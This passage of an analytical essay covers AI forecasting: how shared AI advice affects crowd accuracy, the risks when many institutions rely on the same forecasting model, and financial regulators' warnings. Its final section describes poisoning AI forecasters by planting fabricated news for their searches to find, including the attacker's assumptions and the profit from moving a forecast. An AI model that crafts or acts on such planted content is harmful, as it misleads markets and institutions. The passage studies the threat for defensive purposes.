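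More generally, let V be the crowd's error variance before advice, τ² the AI's error variance and w the weight that everyone gives the AI. After the advice, the crowd's error variance is (1 − w)²V + w²τ², which exceeds V when V < wτ²/(2 − w). At half weight, advice makes the crowd less accurate only if V is less than a third of τ². In the example, advice breaks even when the initial correlation between people's errors is about 0.03. People who follow the same news probably have more strongly correlated errors than that, so advice does harm only if the crowd is unusually independent or the AI is rather poor.

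A self-interested forecaster would give the AI more than half the weight. With these figures, the weight that minimizes one person's error variance is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. If all 100 people in the independent crowd choose this weight, each person's error variance falls to 0.009. But the crowd's rises to 0.0081, nine times what it was without the AI, even though each person used the advice sensibly.

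The result also depends on whether the AI shares the people's mistakes. If its error correlates at 0.5 with the correlated crowd's error, advice lowers the crowd's error variance from 0.0187 to 0.0106, rather than to the 0.0072 expected if the two errors were uncorrelated. A consistent bias is worse. GPT-4o's forecasts in Spiro's data were 12 points too high on average, and people who gave such a model half weight would pick up a bias of 6 points. That would add 0.0036 to the expected squared error of each forecast and of the crowd's average, which is four times the independent crowd's original error.

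### Earlier experiments on social influence

People can make one another's answers more alike without any AI. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked participants to answer factual questions five times in a row. Between rounds, some participants saw the others' answers or the average answer, while a control group saw neither. The answers of those who saw this information moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range, where an outside observer would be less likely to look for it. Participants also grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

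Shared public information can have a similar effect. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people estimated company earnings. Those with access to public information gave too little weight to their private knowledge. Their individual estimates improved but the crowd's got worse, as in the left-hand column of the table.

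Social influence can also make a group more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made 15,562 estimates. In the paper's model, the group's final estimate is a weighted average of one influential person's estimate and the mean of everybody's. This is the same formula as in the advice example, with a person in place of the AI. Concentrated influence tended to help when most of the first estimates were moderate and a few were enormous, because those few would otherwise dominate the average. It tended to hurt when the first estimates were spread evenly around a centre.

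A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a wild guess can pull the average. Crowds estimating quantities with no upper limit, such as prices or numbers of refugees, therefore have more to gain from a shared adviser.

### A randomized trial of AI assistants

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested AI advice on quantities of this kind (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They recruited 1,152 people online and analysed the 991 who passed an attention check and used the chatbot they had been given. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, about five weeks away: the Dow Jones Transportation Average, sea arrivals of refugees and migrants in Europe, the Bitcoin network's computing power, commercial flights in operation, new AI papers, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

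The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, with no internet access. The first had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from the base rate, which is how often similar events had happened before. The researchers told the second to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group's chatbot ran on a much weaker model and had instructions not to make forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4-Turbo chatbots directly for forecasts on six questions, the first missed by 4% to 55% and the second by 13% to 471%. The first was closer on every question.

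Participants' average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured each participant's absolute error, trimmed extreme values and rescaled the errors to make the questions comparable.

The overconfident assistant did surprisingly well because of the Bitcoin question. The correct answer was a very large number, and many participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the overconfident assistant's group was 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which happened to bring it closer to the correct answer. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

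The researchers had also predicted that advice would make the crowd less accurate by making forecasts more alike. They tested this with medians.

| Error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
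| Crowd median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With all six questions included, neither assistant made the crowd worse. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant improved individual forecasts but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as in the example with independent errors. The superforecasting assistant improved both individual and crowd forecasts. These results fit the arithmetic, in which a poor adviser is much more dangerous to a crowd than a good one. But the researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and they conclude that the trial doesn't show a consistent effect on crowds in either direction.

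It's hard to draw further conclusions from the trial. Six questions are very few for judging a crowd, since each gives only one crowd forecast per group, and a single question reverses the result. The description of the method is also ambiguous. It refers to median forecasts, but the calculation may have used the median of the individual errors, which would measure the accuracy of a typical participant rather than the crowd.

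The researchers also did not test directly whether the forecasts became less varied. They do report the spread of participants' errors, which was smaller with either assistant than in the control group on all six questions. Either homogenization or fewer wild guesses would produce this result.

The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people with AI assistance compare with people who have no AI. Xu and colleagues add that the trial doesn't isolate why the assistants helped. Even a bad estimate may steer people away from absurd answers, and discussing a number may make them think harder about it.

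A 2026 AI forecaster with web search would make smaller errors than GPT-4-Turbo, which reduces the danger to the crowd, but people would probably also give its forecasts more weight. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

### Later trials

More recent trials have mostly looked at individuals and small teams. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot with 78 people in teams of three, using 30 questions from Polymarket. Fourteen of the 26 teams could consult a language model, and every member entered their own forecast. Of the 42 people who could consult a model, 24 adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own. Their average Brier score was 0.104, compared with 0.147 for people without AI and 0.055 for the models alone.

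Nine others used the model to confirm a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% every time. The remaining nine went back and forth with the model and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and two of the groups are very small, so the scores don't show that how people used the model made their forecasts better or worse. The more useful finding for crowds is that over half of the people with access to a model largely took its answer, so their w in the example would be close to 1.

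*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports that teams made better sports forecasts with AI agents in the meeting, mainly on questions that members already knew something about. Neither trial measured how shared advice affects the variety or accuracy of a larger crowd's forecasts.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) provides a more direct measurement from cancer diagnosis, comparing the accuracy of committees with what they would have achieved if their members' errors had been independent. All the participants judged the last 15 cases without AI. Among those who had never had AI help, individuals were right 77.8% of the time and committees 82.1%, while independent errors would have given 87.4%. The committees got about 45% of the possible gain from pooling. Among people who had used AI on the first 15 cases, individuals reached 87.7%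 and committees 93.2%, about 68% of the possible gain. In a third group, which had received AI help in a training phase, committees got only about 39% of the possible gain, although individuals were also more accurate than those who had never had AI help. Learning from the same AI can evidently make people's errors more or less varied, depending on how they use it. These results don't cover people who can see the AI's answer while they decide.

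### Looking for AI influence on Metaculus

Spiro looked for homogenization outside the laboratory, in the Metaculus community's forecasts. If forecasters had begun to rely on language models, the community's forecasts should have moved towards those of the models after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.

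The community did move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth as news came in, so Spiro used a regression to separate the two:

change in community forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast).

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which means that if the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's earlier one, the community moved an extra 0.23 points towards it. The estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed to detect it reliably.

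The timing is a bigger weakness. February 2023 was barely two months after ChatGPT's release, and the study represents AI influence with forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which nobody could consult until later. The test could find an effect only if the first version of ChatGPT gave forecasts similar to theirs and people started using it immediately. Spiro also found no change in the variance of community forecasts across questions, but homogenization reduces the variance among people answering the same question, which community medians don't reveal. The null result therefore provides very little evidence about forecasters in 2026.

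In a third study, Spiro tested whether people's mistakes had come to resemble the models'. Spiro divided questions into five subject categories and calculated how far people and models overestimated events in each. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both people and models overestimated by 25 points. For questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text and didn't introduce new ones. If so, a person who consults a model may see it repeat their own mistake and take this as independent confirmation.

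That is plausible, but five categories are too few to establish it. The later period has only eight technology questions and six on health, and according to a permutation test, the change in correlation could easily be chance. Shared luck could also affect the correlations, because Spiro scores people and models against the same outcomes. If several unlikely technologies happened to fail, both would seem to have overestimated technology. Spiro lists a single model bias for each category, apparently combining the two periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. The luck in the models' biases would then mostly match the luck in people's biases from the earlier period, raising that period's correlation more than the later one's.

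### Collecting human and AI forecasts separately

The usual remedy is to ask people for their forecasts before they see the AI's, then combine their forecasts with it. Averaging later doesn't improve the result by itself. If 100 people each give the AI half weight, their average is the same as if an organiser had averaged their unaided forecasts and then given the AI half weight.

This lets the organiser choose a weight that suits the crowd. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the best weight for the AI is V/(V + τ²). In the example, this is about 8% for the independent crowd and 65% for the correlated one. The error variances are then 0.0008 and 0.0065, both lower than without the AI. Individuals seeking to maximise their own accuracy would give the AI a weight of 90% in either case. But an organiser who doesn't know that people have already consulted the AI can count it twice.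 If they gave it half the weight and the organiser does the same, its total weight is 75%.

For yes-or-no decisions, there is a simple procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Let each person be right with probability h and the AI with probability a, with independent errors. The procedure is then right with probability

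ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, this is about 0.83, better than either alone. If a rises to 0.9, the procedure gives about 0.87, which is worse than the AI alone. With h still at 0.7, including the people lowers accuracy once a exceeds about 0.84.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the confirmation tree with ordinary AI advice, using 41,809 human decisions from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, mainly because people often ignored good advice. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice,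 because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage comes from extra human labour.

None of those datasets concerned world events, but an earlier paper by much the same team included some that did. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 52 questions from a US government forecasting competition, 422 questions from ForecastBench, and four other datasets. The method beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets. In five of them, people's decisions were more similar to one another's than to the machine's, so the machine added variety. But the machine alone was more accurate than the combination in all six. The method also reduces each forecast to a yes or no,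 so it treats 55% and 95% the same.

Other results on combining human and AI judgments are also mixed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of doctors and AI models did better than groups of only doctors or only AI models in an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, because doctors often knew the answer when the AI failed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the same advantage in Abels and Lenaerts' mixed groups of 2 to 16. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested forecasts of how new ventures would do, the best human and the best model combined did worse than the model alone.

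Adding AI forecasts can also make a human crowd's forecast worse. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market price had a Brier score of 0.176, and the average of four models scored 0.219. A blend that gave the models 20% of the weight scored 0.179, and one that gave them half scored 0.189. These scores imply that any positive weight on the models would have made the market's forecast worse, so the models' forecasts seem to have contained no useful information that the price didn't already reflect.

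In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), people and software agents traded in the same market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The mixed markets did at least as well as markets of agents alone, except in marketing and education. This is evidence for including people, but because people in such a market can see a price that the agents have already moved, it doesn't show that keeping them independent of the agents helps.

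Collecting human and AI forecasts separately helps preserve information, but combining them improves accuracy only when the people and the AI are similarly accurate or make sufficiently different mistakes. An organiser can check whether either condition holds by keeping both sets of forecasts and scoring them on past questions. A platform could record each person's forecast, then show them the AI's and record any revision. Individuals would still benefit from the AI's advice, and the platform could aggregate their unaided forecasts. These records would also provide the measurements of homogenization that existing studies lack. However, people could still ask a chatbot before they log in, and because top forecasters already use AI for research, a platform may struggle to find an unaided crowd.

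## Many institutions depending on the same forecasts

Institutions that never pool their forecasts can still suffer from shared errors, because they act on those errors at the same time. Monoculture means that many decision-makers depend on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one variety of crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to similar systems, such as those trained on the same data. The wider definition suits AI forecasters better, since two companies can sell different products that run on the same model and news service.

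### How often institutions fail together

Suppose 20 institutions each need warning of a coming crisis, and each has a 0.1 chance of missing it. As with the hundred firms and the port, sharing a forecaster doesn't change the average number of misses, which is two. If they err independently, the chance that at least ten miss it is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20,

which is about 7 in a million. If all 20 share one forecaster, it is 1 in 10. Cases between these extremes are less obvious.

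| Separate forecasters | Institutions using each | At least 10 miss | All 20 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0007% | almost never |
| 5 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

Two forecasters are worse than one by the first measure, because a miss by either causes half the institutions to fail, but ten times better by the second. Which measure matters more depends on how many failures the rest of the system can absorb.

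The table assumes that the forecasters err independently, but there is good evidence that language models don't. Suppose every available model misses the same 5% of crises and independently misses another 5%, for a total of 10%. Then even with 20 separate forecasters, the chance that at least ten institutions miss a given crisis is about 5%.

Joint failure matters only if it does more harm than the same number of separate failures, which happens when nobody is left to cover for those that fail. Suppose each failure does 1 unit of harm, and ten or more failures at once do an extra 50. The expected harm from a crisis is then 2 with independent forecasters and 7 with a shared one. Without the extra harm, it would be 2 in both cases.

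Institutions that share a forecast can still make different decisions. Suppose preparing for an event costs $1 million. An institution that would lose $20 million if caught unprepared should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 5%, while one that would lose $10 million should prepare only above 10%. If the forecast is 8%, the first prepares and the second doesn't. Different stakes therefore give institutions as a group some protection against a forecast that is moderately too low, but none against one that is close to zero.

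### Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether monoculture could also do harm without a crisis, even if failing together is no worse than failing separately. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. Each firm chooses whether to rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

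A firm wants the more accurate ranking if it hires first, or if it hires second after a rival that used its own evaluator. If the rival hired first using the algorithm, the firm can take the algorithm's second choice or an independent evaluator's top choice among the remaining candidates. The evaluator may be the better option in this case, but if the algorithm is accurate enough, its advantage when the firm hires first outweighs any disadvantage when the firm hires second. The firm then does better on average by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does.

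Both firms can nevertheless end up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this under two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either is worth more on average than its second choice. A fresh opinion is then better than going further down the old list.
- A firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the best candidate is more likely to be left.

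For any level of human accuracy, there is then some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt, even though both would do better if neither did.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. Human evaluators and the algorithm both rank them according to the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

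| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever option the other firm chooses, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each. They would have gotten 62.1 each with their own evaluators. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, neither firm hires that person. With two separate evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time, even though each evaluator is worse than the algorithm.

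The loss is only about half a per cent, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 61% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, both would be better off for having adopted it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, welfare is about 4% lower than with human evaluators, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett–Luce, a different standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the loss can be severe if some candidates would cost a firm more than they contribute, since total welfare can then turn negative.

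Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, cited earlier), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm chooses its advice selfishly, total welfare is still at least half of what the best possible assignment of advice would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof compares the people hired under the two assignments. If rivals have already hired people worth at least half the best total, the selfish total is at least half too. Otherwise, more than half is still available to firms that switch to the advice they would have used under the best assignment. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

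The limit requires that no candidate has a negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as sources become systematically biased, and disappears if their bias is unrestricted. Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring. It rules out disastrous losses, but it allows a loss of 40% and doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

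### From hiring to forecasting

The model depends on firms competing for the same candidates, since a firm can't hire someone another firm has already hired. But two hospitals can both use the best available forecast to prepare for the same wave of influenza. The result therefore applies most directly where institutions use forecasts to compete for something scarce, as when traders look for underpriced contracts or investors choose between startups.

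The model's assumption that a candidate is worth the same to every firm fits forecasting better than hiring, because an event either happens or doesn't for all institutions. The assumption that private evaluators are independent is much more doubtful, since analysts at different institutions read the same news and often each other's reports. Each firm in the model must also choose a single ranking, whereas an institution can average an AI forecast with its own analysts' view for a few dollars. Averaging would give it some of the shared source's accuracy while keeping some independence. Copying the AI forecast or replacing the analysts removes this option.

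Kleinberg and Raghavan also measure welfare by adding up the value of the hires, so they add no penalty for firms failing together. This makes their result more surprising, but it means their theorem can't support the usual worry about joint failure in floods, wars or epidemics. In those cases, the argument against monoculture depends on the extra harm from failing together, which someone would have to estimate for each kind of crisis.

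### When every system fails the same case

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the losses of the firms. Bommasani and colleagues looked instead at the people being judged. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. To separate this from ordinary inaccuracy, they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

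share of people failed by every system / product of the systems' failure rates.

A ratio of 1 means that the systems' failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In forecasting, the "person" might be a country. If three forecasters each miss 10% of civil conflicts and their errors are independent, all three would miss the same conflict 0.1% of the time. If all three actually miss 2% of conflicts, the ratio is 20. Some of that overlap would come from conflicts that nobody could have foreseen, so the ratio should be compared with the ratio for human analysts covering the same countries.

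Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they used US census records to train separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. Some sets of models were trained on the same people's records, and others on separate samples of the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally increased the overlap in failures, although not in every case. In the German credit results, which they report in detail, error rates were almost identical whether or not the models shared records, so someone checking accuracy alone would have seen almost no difference.

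Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models adapted from a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that broader training kept the adapted models from learning the dataset's quirks. The experiments provide a way to measure how often today's AI forecasters fail on the same cases, but the results don't show how often that happens, because the systems tested were much simpler than a 2026 forecaster and the effect of shared training data shrank as the datasets grew.

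The measurement would be useful because average scores can hide repeated failure. Suppose 2% of a forecaster's questions concern countries with little news coverage, and its Brier score is 0.25 on those and 0.10 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.103, barely worse than if it did equally well everywhere. If aid agencies all use such forecasters to decide where to store emergency supplies, the same countries could go without supplies year after year. If the agencies relied on separate analysts instead, one agency might store supplies for a country that another had overlooked.

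Human decision-makers also make some of the same mistakes as one another. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers often agreed before employers used algorithms, partly because they shared prejudices. But those prejudices were stronger at some firms than at others. In one study the paper cites, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants had a better chance elsewhere. When many firms use the same vendor, some of that variation can disappear. The hiring-software company HireVue had 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. There seems to be no comparable count for AI forecasters.

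### What financial authorities know

Central banks have discussed monoculture more than most public bodies, although their main concern is AI in trading, not probability forecasts. On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt the wider market. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. In early 2025, he had warned of "herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reported.

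Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar argument in June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, but that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. This is somewhat less reassuring for forecasting than for trading, because a research assistant that gives twenty fund managers the same wrong probability can lead them into the same position even if it places no orders itself.

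A European Central Bank (ECB) special feature on AI adoption, published on 18 November, found that dependence on a few providers could expose institutions to common risks even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić treats reliance on a small group of providers as an operational risk. An outage at a shared provider could leave banks without a service, but the service would still appear to work normally if the provider's forecasts were wrong.

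The evidence behind these warnings is of several kinds, and little of it concerns herding directly.

| Evidence | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption survey | About 20% of EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 points in a year | Whether they use the same models, or use them to forecast |
| Usage data from Anthropic | Automation rose from 27% to 39% of task-oriented Claude.ai interactions between January and August 2025 | Whether financial institutions did the same |
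| Opinion survey | 87% of the Federal Reserve's contacts named AI as a salient risk | How likely the risk is |
| Theory | Independent choices can lead firms to a worse result | How large the loss is in practice |

Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists the surveyed contacts' worries as cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and falling share prices if AI earnings disappoint. Barr added herd-like trading to the list himself, so the survey doesn't show that 87% of contacts were worried about it.

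Neither Breeden's speech nor the news reports of Barr's speech and the ECB's feature describe a measured case of institutions herding because they used the same AI. Measuring this would be hard, because institutions that read the same news can move together without any AI. Researchers would need to know which system each institution used and compare users of the same system with users of different ones. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents might cause herding. These simulations could show that AI agents can cause herding, but not that they already do so in real markets.

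### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The best-known case of a shared financial strategy going wrong is portfolio insurance, which many pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit losses by selling stock-index futures as the market fell. A fund selling alone could expect to find buyers, but on 19 October 1987 many funds tried to sell at once, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) says the strategy triggered the crash, and compares it to the brief "flash crash" of 2010, when automated orders set off a cascade of further orders. Economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash, because share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used it.

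The case shows that a strategy can be reasonable for one user and dangerous when many adopt it, but otherwise the comparison with AI forecasters is loose. The funds shared a rule that required them to sell after a fall, whatever they expected prices to do next, so a more accurate forecast would not have changed what they had to do. Their selling also pushed prices down, which triggered more selling under the rule. A wrong influenza forecast will leave the hospitals that share it unprepared at the same time, but the error won't make the epidemic grow. The analogy is closest for automated traders who act on the same forecast, since forecasts can move prices, and weakest for institutions that have weeks to deliberate and whose decisions don't affect the event.

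### When a shared forecaster is still the better choice

Monoculture's critics can make it sound as if variety were valuable whatever it costs. But if the shared forecaster is accurate enough, it produces fewer failures of every kind, including joint ones. In the example with 20 institutions, suppose the shared forecaster misses a crisis with probability q instead of 0.1. Its expected cost is 20q for the separate failures plus 50q for failing together. The cost with independent forecasters is still about 2, so the shared forecaster is better if

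70q < 2, or q < 0.029.

To be the better choice, the shared forecaster would have to miss less than a third as many crises as the independent forecasters. This demanding standard depends entirely on how much extra harm results when institutions fail together. If failing together does no extra harm, the shared forecaster is better whenever q is below 0.1.

The standard is also easier to meet if the institutions weren't independent before they shared a forecaster. Suppose their own analysts copy one another or follow the same theories, so that ten or more institutions already miss 5% of crises together. The expected loss under the old arrangement is then 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.5, and the shared forecaster is better if q is below 0.064. Something like this seems to have happened in lending before the financial crisis of 2008, without language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars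 Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared the industry's converging methods of judging credit to a crop vulnerable to a single pest.

Some institutions would gain more accuracy than others from a shared AI forecaster. The best systems only roughly match top human forecasters, so a firm that already employs a good team would gain little accuracy and might lose independence. Most institutions have no such team. For a small charity that now relies on one overworked employee's guess, a shared AI forecast is probably a large improvement, and the charity's failure may do little damage to others. Large banks have better alternatives and much more to lose from failing together, so the case for using different forecasters is stronger for them.

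However, q is the chance of missing a crisis, and accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't quite measure that. Crises are rare enough that few forecasters have a long record on them. A shared system could be better than human analysts on a thousand routine questions but no better at predicting a crisis that affects all 20 institutions.

### Monitoring and required variety

The ECB's feature calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The lack of data is a long-standing problem. According to GRIP's *FSB report highlights need to minimise AI risk to financial stability*, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that limited data on AI use made vulnerabilities hard to track.

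One measure of concentration is the effective number of providers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of users, the effective number is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. But if the two larger vendors run on the same underlying model, they should be counted as one provider with 80%, and the effective number falls to about 1.5. A regulator who counted only vendors would miss this overlap. One who counted underlying models would still miss that some systems get their articles from the same news service, or that different models make the same mistakes.

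A supervisor could measure shared errors more directly by asking institutions to put the same hundred questions to whatever systems they use, then checking whether the systems get the same ones wrong. This would cost only a few dollars a question and would reveal dependence that contracts don't show. Like any test on ordinary questions, it would be less informative about errors during crises.

Requiring institutions to use different forecasters is a stronger measure, and its value depends on how different the available forecasters are. If the 20 institutions used five independent forecasters that each miss 10% of crises, the expected cost would fall from 7 to about 2.4. If each forecaster still missed 10%, including 5% that all five miss, the cost would fall only to about 4.6. The rule could also push institutions towards worse forecasters. If each of the five missed 15% of crises, including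 8% that they all miss, the cost would be about 7.2, slightly more than with the single shared forecaster. A regulator would therefore need the data that concentration monitoring is meant to provide before imposing such a rule.

Limiting the damage may be easier than changing the forecasts. Breeden suggests studying safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp move in prices, and kill switches that could stop faulty AI systems across a whole market. These don't require anyone to know in advance which forecast is wrong, but they only work for activity that an authority can stop, which excludes events such as floods.

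*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) proposes segmenting markets so that part of the financial system is less dependent on AI and can serve as a human fallback. The proposal addresses a different problem, that AI agents may learn to predict people while people can't understand the agents. A human segment could also provide independent judgements if the AI systems all failed together, but only if its traders weren't consulting the same systems before they traded.

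## Planted news and the manipulation of forecasts

When many institutions act on the same forecasts, outsiders have a reason to manipulate them, and planting news is an easy way to do it. Planted news is fabricated or distorted material that someone publishes so that an AI forecaster's search will find it. An invented lawsuit or resignation looks like any other recent development once the search has added it to the model's context.

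*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early warning that planted news could manipulate AI forecasts. It also noted that these forecasts are largely safe from the usual way of manipulating a prediction market, which is to buy enough contracts to move the price. In autumn 2026, two studies measured how well planted content works.

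### What a manipulator needs and stands to gain

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) and *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) both assume a weak attacker who can only publish text. The attacker can't see or change the model, its instructions or its searches, and gets no feedback on whether an article worked. The attacker knows which question to target and succeeds if the forecast probability moves the intended way, regardless of how the event turns out.

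Lu and Zhang argue that shifting a probability by 20 points is valuable to someone manipulating a market or a policy decision, and smaller shifts can be enough when decisions depend on thresholds. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, and several trading programs buy it whenever the AI forecast is at least ten points above the price. When a false story raises the forecast from 62% to 72%, they all buy. If their buying lifts the price to 65 cents, someone who had bought 10,000 contracts at 60 cents can sell them for a $500 profit, before fees. Similarly, an institution that prepares for a crisis only when the forecast exceeds 5% will stop preparing if a false story lowers it from 8% to 4%.

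Some manipulators would have political motives. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Fortune (2026) described how wealthy partisans might bid up the betting odds on their candidate without caring about the money they lost. The candidate could then cite the odds to raise funds and win endorsements, and discouraged opponents might not vote. Partisans could use a widely quoted AI forecast in the same way, and planting a false article to sway it costs much less than a large losing bet.

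One article can also reach many forecasters, because the manipulator doesn't have to target a particular one. Suppose a user takes the median of five AI forecasts, and a false article reverses any forecast whose search finds it. If all five systems share one news search with a 30% chance of finding the article, the article reverses the median 30% of the time. If they use five independent searches, each with the same 30% chance, at least three must find it, which happens 16% of the time. But if each search has a 90% chance of finding the article, the median is reversed 99% of the time with independent searches, compared with 90% with a shared one. Separate searches reduce the risk only if each is more likely to miss the article than to find it.

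### One false article on each of 491 questions

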